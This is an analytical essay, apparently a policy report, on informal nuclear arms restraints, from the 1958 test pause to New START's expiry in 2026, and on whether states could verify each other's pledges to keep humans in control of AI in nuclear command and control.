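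Both militaries withdrew their weapons quickly. By May 1992 Russia said it had brought home every tactical warhead from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security, estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn from service. Most were Soviet. Withdrawal removed the weapons from troops and ships, but many then spent years in storage before they were dismantled.

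Both sides had reasons to want the cuts anyway. The US Army's short-range weapons in West Germany would mostly have exploded on German soil, and after reunification their purpose was unclear. The Navy found nuclear weapons on ships a nuisance because they needed guards and special training, and some foreign ports turned the ships away. Moscow was afraid of losing warheads to breakaway republics. Sokov and Potter think the method's main attraction for later governments is that a president can make such cuts without asking a legislature.

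The weak point of the initiatives, which NTI calls "reciprocal unilateral commitments", was that nobody could verify them. They were politically binding, but neither side had a right to inspect the other. Russia never published how many tactical weapons it started with, so outsiders could not have confirmed that it had destroyed a third of its naval ones even if they had watched the work. American aid paid for safer railway wagons and storage sites, which gave US officials a partial view of how Russia moved its warheads, but they did not see Russia dismantle them.

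Doubts about Russian compliance became public in 2004, when Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, expressed concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Russia had largely carried out the initiatives, and that they were goodwill gestures that created no obligations. The second argument suggests that the ministry was not fully confident in the first. In later compliance reports, the United States complained in particular about warheads for ground-launched missiles, all of which Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate. In 2023 Russia said it had moved tactical warheads to Belarus. The promises of 1991–92 did not clearly forbid this, but it partly reversed their most useful result, which was to gather the weapons in one country.

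Outside analysts now estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. Even if the lowest estimate for 1991 and the highest for today are right, Russia has cut its stock by more than 85 per cent. Some of the cut would have happened without the initiatives, because Soviet warheads had short service lives and Russia couldn't afford to replace them all in the 1990s. But the initiatives were clearly a success for American security, despite the violations Washington alleges.

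The American half of this mutual restraint may now be ending. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's nuclear review will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more types of tactical weapon. By 2032, the Navy plans to field a nuclear-capable sea-launched cruise missile on attack submarines, from which Bush removed such weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also recommended authorising a new ground-launched tactical weapon, of a kind Bush promised to destroy altogether. Because no treaty binds the United States to Bush's commitments, it could abandon them without formally withdrawing or giving notice.

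Russia's remaining tactical weapons are part of the reason. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia's larger number of these weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The initiatives never required equal numbers, and there were no inspections to check whether Russia was reducing its stock on schedule.

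### Two pauses in nuclear testing

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in March 1958, just after finishing a large series and shortly before the United States was due to begin one. President Eisenhower called this propaganda, and the American tests went ahead. But in August he offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. Britain did the same. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped too.

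The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing without a text setting out what they had promised. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow complained that a Western power was still testing. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields, on the grounds that they were too small to count as tests.

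The pause ended during the Berlin crisis. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including one in October of about 50 megatons. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test but had prepared much less. President Kennedy concluded that an open society could not keep its best scientists waiting for tests that might never happen. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, came out of the Geneva talks.

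The second pause in nuclear testing has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, France and China in 1996, and India and Pakistan in 1998. Only North Korea has openly tested in this century, most recently in 2017. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would make a test ban legally binding, but 44 named states must ratify it first, and several have refused, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant counted 179 ratifications at the treaty's 30th anniversary in September 2026.

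Two things help explain why this pause has outlasted the earlier one. First, the United States gains more from preventing other states' tests than it loses by not testing. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, far more than China, and its laboratories have since learned to maintain warheads with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. Second, the treaty's monitoring stations have been operating even though the treaty has not entered into force, and they detected all six North Korean tests.

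On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered what he called the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not that department, tests nuclear weapons. They added that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. Within a week President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that other countries would follow a full American test with their own and use the chance to catch up.

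The United States does not appear to have carried out an explosive nuclear test since the order. Its laboratories have worked on detection instead. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to American allegations that China is testing in secret. A "decoupled" explosion takes place in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock that reaches distant seismometers. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss the allegations, according to the Arms Control Association.

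The restraint on large nuclear explosions still holds, and the dispute is over explosions small enough to hide. If the allegations are true, China has been doing what Los Alamos did in 1960, though outsiders can't easily judge the scale. The danger to the wider restraint is that the United States responds by testing openly.

### Keeping to limits that no treaty enforces

The closest precedent for the present state of US–Russian arms control is the pair of agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first froze the number of missile launchers. It expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a second. They signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250, and set lower limits for missiles with several warheads. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped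 its progress in the US Senate, which never approved it.

SALT II never entered into force, and Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it as "fatally flawed". As president, he still said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 the Navy took an older missile submarine out of service so that a new one would not break a limit. Both countries could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and they had agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Their diplomats also kept meeting in a commission that handled complaints. Observance was selective, since Moscow never made the cut of about 250 launchers that SALT II would have required.

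Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden type of missile and of encrypting the data from its test flights. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on SALT. That November the Air Force exceeded one of the SALT limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being. Neither country rushed to build more weapons, and a year later they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

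The restraint on these missiles later had an informal phase. When the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States had accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region unless American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the banned missile. In 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections, which NATO also declined. The US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine that November. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its pledge. Russia now had a new missile to deploy, and it sent the Oreshnik to Belarus within months.

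### New START after its expiry

Putin made a similar offer about New START the following month. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On 22 September 2025 he said Russia would keep to those numbers for a year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that he did not ask for an agreement or even an American announcement. But he would not continue if Washington upset the balance of deterrence, for example by putting missile interceptors in space. After the year, Russia would decide whether to keep observing the limits.

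The White House press secretary said Putin's offer to extend New START's deployment limits for one year sounded "pretty good", and Trump later called it a good idea. No formal reply had reached Moscow by 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired. That night the Russian Foreign Ministry said it assumed both parties were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations", in a statement quoted by the Indiana newspaper The Republic. On the day of expiry Trump turned the offer down and called for nuclear experts to work on a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi had reportedly been discussing an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed those talks, but American officials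 did not.

Six days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still observing the limits and would continue to only as long as the United States did not exceed them. He added that Washington seemed in no hurry to do so. His statement is consistent with the ministry's, since Russia considered itself legally free to exceed the limits but chose for the moment not to.

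Neither country is publicly known to have exceeded the limits since then. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that Washington was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. But he said it was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. In late October, Balzer (2026) still argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration "would be right to upload warheads", which suggests it had not begun.

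American preparations have gone further than Lavrov's remark in February implied. Congress has paid for work to reopen missile tubes on the Ohio-class submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles. To comply with New START, the Navy had closed four tubes on each of its 14 submarines, or 56 in all. In March 2023, when the United States last published its figures under the treaty, it had 662 deployed missiles and bombers. If the Navy reopened and filled all 56 tubes, with every submarine in service, the total would be 718, above the old ceiling of 700. Reopening the tubes takes time in port, so shipyard schedules may explain the restraint so far as much as policy does.

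The United States has a decent case for staying within New START's limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, warned senators in February that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. Supporters of a build-up reply that the limits did not account for China's growing arsenal. The Pentagon officials who previewed the nuclear review in August did not say whether the United States would deploy more strategic warheads.

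Diplomacy has not replaced the treaty. Kimball wrote in September that the administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China since the treaty expired. On 20 October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia saw no preconditions for resuming arms control talks with the United States, the state agency RIA Novosti reported. Three weeks later Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret in a declaration that Putin's proposal had not taken effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

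Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on arsenals. They also gave no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The year Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

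Some older arrangements have outlived New START. According to Vesti, Ryabkov said in June that the hotlines between Moscow and Washington still worked and that the two countries still had arrangements to notify each other of ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises. These notifications are made under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989, which have no expiry date. Sending them costs almost nothing, and each side badly wants to receive the other's.

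### Promises outside arms control talks

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. His advisers had told him that the weapons were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the United States was giving up little. It also hoped to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But in 1975 a Senate inquiry found that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory, against the president's instructions.

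Nixon's decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a binding ban with no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. An accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Soviet officials may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections Washington had no good way to prove them wrong. Legal status alone can't explain which restraints states keep, since the Soviet Union broke the binding ban while Nixon's unilateral promise lasted.

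Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in January 1994 to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Britain made the same agreement with Russia a month later, and China made one with Russia that year and another with the United States in 1998. American officers gave their missiles targets in the open ocean or no targets at all, so a missile launched by accident might land in the sea. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said crews could reload wartime targets in seconds or minutes. He also believed that a Russian missile fired by accident would revert to its wartime target. The P5 states repeated in January 2022 that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at each other, but no outsider has ever been able to check these claims.

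A more recent American promise is easier to check. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. In April 2022 the United States said it would no longer carry out tests of this kind, which leave debris that endangers every country's satellites. More than 30 governments have made the same promise, and 155 voted for a UN resolution supporting it that December. But China, India and Russia, the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite this way, have not joined. No country is known to have carried out such a test since 2021. The United States gave up only a kind of test that it no longer much needed, and it keeps its ability to destroy satellites.

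### What the cases have in common

| Restraint | How long it held | Cheap to keep? | Could rivals see compliance? | Prompt reply in kind? | Related treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Nearly three years | Less so each year | Yes, except for tiny yields | Yes | Under negotiation |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Still holds | Yes | Hardly | No | Signed in 1972 |
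| SALT II limits, 1979 | Seven years | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Signed, never in force |
| US tactical withdrawals, 1991 | 35 years, with plans to reverse them | Yes, until recently | Partly | Yes, in eight days | START just signed |
| Soviet and Russian tactical cuts, 1991–92 | Disputed | Mostly | No | It was the reply | START just signed |
| Restraint on test explosions, 1990s | Still holds for large explosions | Yes, for the United States | Yes, except for small yields | Within a few years | Signed in 1996, not in force |
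| Detargeting, 1994 | Nominally still holds | Yes | No | Made jointly | None |
| US anti-satellite test pledge, 2022 | Still holds | Yes | Yes | Not from rivals | None |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Six years, disputed from the start | Until the Oreshnik was ready | Disputed | No | Just ended |
| New START limits, 2026 | Ten months so far | Yes, for now | Launchers yes, warheads hardly | No formal reply | Just expired |

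Whether a restraint lasts seems to depend most on how much a state gives up by keeping it. The restraints that clearly ended did so when a government had a weapon it wanted to test or deploy. In 1961 the Soviet Union had new bombs to test, in 1986 the United States had cruise missiles for its bombers, and in 2025 Russia had the Oreshnik. Bush's naval promise may end the same way over the sea-launched cruise missile. Keeping a human in the loop is easy today, as Bush's cuts were in 1991, because the armed forces don't want what they are giving up.

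It is less clear that visible compliance makes a promise last. The Soviet Union went ahead with its tests in 1961, and the United States with its extra bomber in 1986, even though everyone could see them. But visibility did limit the dispute afterwards. Soviet leaders knew in 1986 how far the United States had exceeded the SALT ceiling, and could decide that they didn't need to respond. By contrast, the argument about Russia's tactical warheads has lasted more than 20 years because neither side can settle it.

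A quick reply was very useful in 1991, because Gorbachev left office within three months of Bush's speech and Bush lost the election the next year. But Nixon's renunciation has lasted without an honest Soviet reply, and the test moratorium collapsed even though all three governments had joined it within days. Russia's two recent offers got no formal American promise in return, and one has lapsed. Washington had reasons to distrust Moscow before either offer, though, so the lack of a reply may be a result of the trouble between them rather than its cause.

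Governments also made most of these promises while negotiating a treaty, just after signing one or just after losing one, which gave them definitions and numbers to use. Putin could offer in one sentence to keep New START's limits because American and Russian negotiators had already spent months agreeing what counted as a deployed warhead. Governments that make promises about AI in nuclear command have no such text to borrow from.

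Ten cases can't prove much about any of these conditions. The cases are well known, and offers that rivals ignored from the start are easy to forget, so promises without a treaty probably fail more often than the table suggests. The conditions also tend to occur together. The end of the Cold War made restraint a small sacrifice, replies quick and treaties easy to sign, and it alone could explain most of what happened between 1991 and 1994. Knowing that a state kept a restraint also makes it easy to assume that the sacrifice was small. The Navy's complaints and the advice to Nixon are better evidence than most, because they date from before the outcome was known.

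The table is least reliable where rivals could not see compliance, because "still holds" may mean only that nobody has caught a violation. This is a particular problem for promises about AI. The 1994 agreement on targeting is the closest match to such a promise, since it also concerns settings inside a weapon system that officers can change quickly and outsiders can't inspect. It has lasted on paper for more than 30 years, but there is no public evidence of how the missiles are actually set.

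## Can one state tell whether another is keeping its promise?

Satellites can count missile silos, but a promise about software is much harder to check. From orbit, a warning centre where an officer validates every alert looks the same as one where a program raises the alarm by itself. An inspector inside the building might not be able to tell them apart either, because the officer could still be sitting at the console even if the program no longer waited for an answer. Even an inspector who read and approved all the code could not be sure that the same code would be running the next day.

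Physical weapons have been hard to inspect too, but inspectors usually had something to measure. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart with a detector that picked up neutrons from the warheads. Experts from both sides could test the detector and agree on what a reading meant. AI has no such instrument. Some researchers examine the internal parts of neural networks to work out what they are doing, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the results would not yet settle a dispute among AI experts, let alone one between two suspicious governments.

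The same program can also serve several purposes. Software that merges radar and satellite data might assist an officer or replace one, depending on how it is configured, and the air force may use it to track ordinary aircraft as well.

### What outsiders know about Perimetr

Russia's Perimetr system, also known as Dead Hand, is the best-known case of automation in nuclear command, but outsiders know little about how it works today.

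The design of the Soviet Perimetr system is fairly well documented, and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises it. Once someone had activated Perimetr, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Soviet engineers also built rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan launched on an order from one of these rockets. Perimetr went on duty soon afterwards. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was still on duty.

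By these accounts, a person stays in the loop, though not the president. People who worked on the system have said the Soviet leadership considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Articles that describe Perimetr as a computer that would start a nuclear war by itself go beyond this evidence. It is not publicly known whether Russia has added machine learning, whether the system now has a mode that bypasses the bunker crew, or when commanders switch it on. In July 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system, also called the Dead Hand, in a threat to Donald Trump. Trump announced that he was moving two submarines in response, but neither man revealed anything new about the system.

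American intelligence could follow the test flights of Perimetr's rockets, but a flight doesn't show who or what gives the order. The system had been in service for about eight years when the public learned of it in 1993 from Bruce Blair, who had talked to Soviet specialists. If Russia replaced the bunker crew with software, other governments would probably find out from a spy or a defector, if they found out at all.

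### What a promise tells a rival

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states can restrain each other without a treaty or much trust. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote that limiting an arms race could be "a more tacit and less formal process" than treaty negotiation. Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid false alarms and panic, and he thought this common interest did not depend on good faith. His best example was the testing pause that began in 1958, when the main penalty a cheater could expect was that the other side would resume testing too.

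Political scientists call this tacit bargaining, which *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) defines as a state's attempt to influence another state's policy through its own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. This works only if the other state can see the behaviour. Schelling admitted that the testing pause might not cover "the most easily disguised tests". Almost any change to warning software is easy to disguise. A government can't credibly say it will keep its operators as long as its rival does if it can't tell when the rival removes them.

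*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to make their words believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

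A pledge to keep a human in the loop is a weak way to tie a government's hands. Voters notice when a president threatens war and then backs down, but they can't punish a president for a software update they never hear about. Relying on a state's reputation is therefore not a full alternative to checking its promise, since its reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the breach.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little such a pledge should change a rival's mind. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that a rival government is sincere about human control. Suppose also that 95% of sincere governments would make the pledge, but that 90% of insincere ones would too, since it costs them almost nothing. The analyst's new estimate is the share of pledging governments that are sincere:

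(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Suppose 60% of sincere governments would make a particular sacrifice, but only 10% of insincere ones would. By the same calculation, the chance that a government that makes it is sincere is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%.

| What the analyst sees | Share of sincere governments | Share of insincere governments | New estimate that the rival is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
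| A pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No pledge | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No costly act | 40% | 90% | 31% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When nearly every state makes a promise, refusing to make it is more informative than making it. Repeating the promise adds little, since even ten such pledges would raise the estimate only to about 63% if each were independent evidence, which they would not be. Analysts should read the last row cautiously, because many sincere governments also avoid costly acts.

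Even a convincing signal can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that the standard models treat a state's intentions as fixed, while governments change leaders and change their minds. Intentions about nuclear command can change too. If a sincere government has a one-in-five chance of becoming insincere before the next crisis, and an insincere one has no chance of becoming sincere, the analyst's estimate falls from 86% to about 69%.

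### What a costly act could be

To show that a government will keep its promise, an action has to burden mainly governments that intend to cheat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2023 that large investments in facilities for testing AI could signal commitment as a sunk cost. But a government that planned to automate its launches would want good test facilities too, so building them would reveal little about its intentions.

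A rival could learn much more if a state slowed down its launch process. The state could store its warheads away from its missiles, or keep its submarines at several days' notice to fire, as Britain says it does. Either step would remove most of the benefit of automation for a government that wanted it in order to fire quickly, so a government content to let people decide would lose less. Satellites might detect trucks carrying warheads from a storage site to a missile base, but a rival could not see a submarine's notice to fire. Slowing the launch would make the software matter less, though it would not prove anything about the software itself.

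Separating warheads from missiles would still be risky for a sincere government. If it fears a surprise attack on its missiles, it may refuse, however firmly it believes in human control. That is why only 60% of sincere governments take this step in the example, and the true figure for the United States and Russia may be much lower.

CSET also describes instalment costs, which a government incurs repeatedly over time. Hosting foreign observers every year would be an example. This kind of signal suits the problem Patell and Guest raise, because a new government would have to continue it or visibly stop.

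### Enough access to catch cheating, too much for security

Costly acts make cheating less likely. Inspection might catch it, and a pair of political scientists have worked out when states will accept enough inspection for a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. If the watcher relies on its own intelligence, and if discounting of the future is left out for simplicity, a deal can hold only when:

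[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the deal that the cheater stands to lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the temptation.

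Under this formula, secret software changes are harder to deter than secret missile programmes because software is quick and cheap to change. Suppose that S is 4 and G is 10. A secret missile programme might have a 10% chance of success in each period and cost 0.5, so a 3% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a secret software change has a 30% chance of success and costs 0.05, deterring it requires a chance of detection of about 63%. Satellites can easily provide a 3% chance of detection, but it is hard to see what would provide 63%.

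If G is small enough, the right side of the formula is negative and the deal needs no monitoring. This may be the case for human control today.

When a state has a real temptation to break its promise, the other state needs access to check on it, and granting that access can make the inspected state less safe. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspectors learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s, even after suspending its weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. The obstruction then convinced the US government that he was hiding weapons.

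Nuclear command is probably close to the worst case for this trade-off. An inspector who learned how a warning program recognises a missile would also learn how to hide a missile from it or make it report one that wasn't there. To check that no second program could send a launch order, the inspector would need to know every route an order could take, which is also what an attacker would need to know to block it.

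*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. It assesses 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The harder the two versions are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look, and the more widely the technology is used, the more unrelated secrets they will come across.

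| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and a technology can move into or out of it. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles but could not reliably distinguish Soviet missiles from space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. It therefore demanded inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were still on open pads, so the United States could drop the demand. Satellites moved into the dead zone. American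 and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but could not agree on how to show that a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs was not there to destroy it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, because any evidence of its purpose is in code that states won't disclose. This is a forecast, since their data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It may also be too pessimistic about nuclear command, which uses specialised software at a small number of sites and so resembles a uranium plant more than AI in general. But most American nuclear command systems also support conventional forces, so an inspector would see far more than nuclear secrets.

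### Would a state gain by removing the human?

A pledge needs more checking when states are more tempted to break it. One possible temptation is to coerce an opponent. In a nuclear crisis, each leader may doubt that the other would launch, because launching would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer, so a threat that a computer will carry out could be more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, he decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch the nuclear strike automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that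 the system is on. The first survey stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The two later surveys left that sentence out.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
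| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons, so the automated threat had fewer drawbacks for Russia than the researchers had expected.

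The MPs thought an automated threat was no more likely to be carried out than one under human control, yet they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't show which is right. Only 117 MPs answered questions about an imaginary war, so the result is modest evidence that a leader could gain something by removing human control. It is weaker evidence that a leader would try, because he would also be giving up control over whether his own country survived.

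The experiment also removed the verification problem, since participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In reality, Putin would have to prove it, perhaps by demonstrating the system. The kind of cheating most useful for coercion is therefore also the easiest to detect, because the cheating state has to make it known.

A state might also automate to ensure that it could retaliate after losing its leaders. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this case for an American "dead hand" in War on the Rocks in 2019. Such a system would deter better if enemies knew about it, yet the Soviet Union kept its own, Perimetr, secret. A government that only wanted to assess warnings a minute faster would have no reason to tell anyone, so undisclosed changes in warning centres most need checking.

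### Four partial checks

Full inspection of nuclear command is very unlikely, but states could allow each other a more limited view. Governments have given this little thought. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, proposes four groups of confidence-building measures (renouncing some uses of AI, agreeing on standards, training officials and improving crisis communications) but has no group for checking compliance.

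The easiest check is for a state to publish its procedures. The United States could state that an operator must validate every missile warning before it reaches the president, and specify what the operator has to look at first. Rivals would learn what Washington means by a "critical" action. Legislators and potential whistleblowers would have a rule to compare with practice, so a breach would be more likely to become public and the pledge would constrain the government a little more. But a published rule doesn't show whether crews follow it, and no military would publish the thresholds at which its software raises an alarm.

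A state could also invite observers to an exercise. There is a partial precedent from the end of 1999, when Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched missile-warning data in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. The Americans had already processed the data they saw, and the permanent joint centre that the two governments later agreed to build in Moscow never opened. Observers at an exercise could see how long operators take to respond and whether they overrule the software. They would learn more if they could choose the simulated false alarm, because the hosts could not rehearse their response. However, software can behave differently under observation. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A warning system could similarly have a wartime setting that is never used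 in front of observers.

Exchanges on testing methods, which American officials have already discussed with China, would reveal how seriously each side takes the problem. If Chinese engineers explained how they test a model on contradictory sensor data, American engineers could judge whether the method was sound and perhaps copy it. China would not have to hand over the model or the results, so the Americans would not know whether it had applied the method to its real warning system, or what it did if the model failed. Such talks are more useful for improving both sides' software than for detecting broken promises.

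Some technical proposals are designed to let an inspector confirm one fact without learning others. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. A state could give its rival the hash of its approved warning software. An inspector could later compute the hash of the installed copy and compare the two without reading the code. A match would show that nobody had changed that program, but not what the program does or whether other programs were running beside it. Every routine security update would also change the hash, so the installed copy would no longer match.

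Hashes could also protect records of human decisions. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed records of attacks by remotely operated weapons and deposit the hashes, so that nobody could rewrite the records before an investigation. There are no nuclear launch orders to record, but warning centres assess real rocket launches all the time, including other countries' missile tests. A log could show that an officer had validated each one, and a rival could compare it with the known times of its own launches. The log would also reveal how quickly the sensors had detected them, so a military might agree to show only old entries. It could not show whether the officer had thought about the warning or just pressed a button.

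The most convincing check would be of hardware rather than software. If a launch circuit physically cannot close until two people turn their keys, an inspector can look at the switch and trace the wires. The inspection might reveal enough about the launcher to worry its owner, but much less than the code of a warning system would. However, no such switch can guarantee that a person judges whether an attack is real. Human control is therefore most feasible to verify at the launch itself and hardest to verify in the assessment of warnings.

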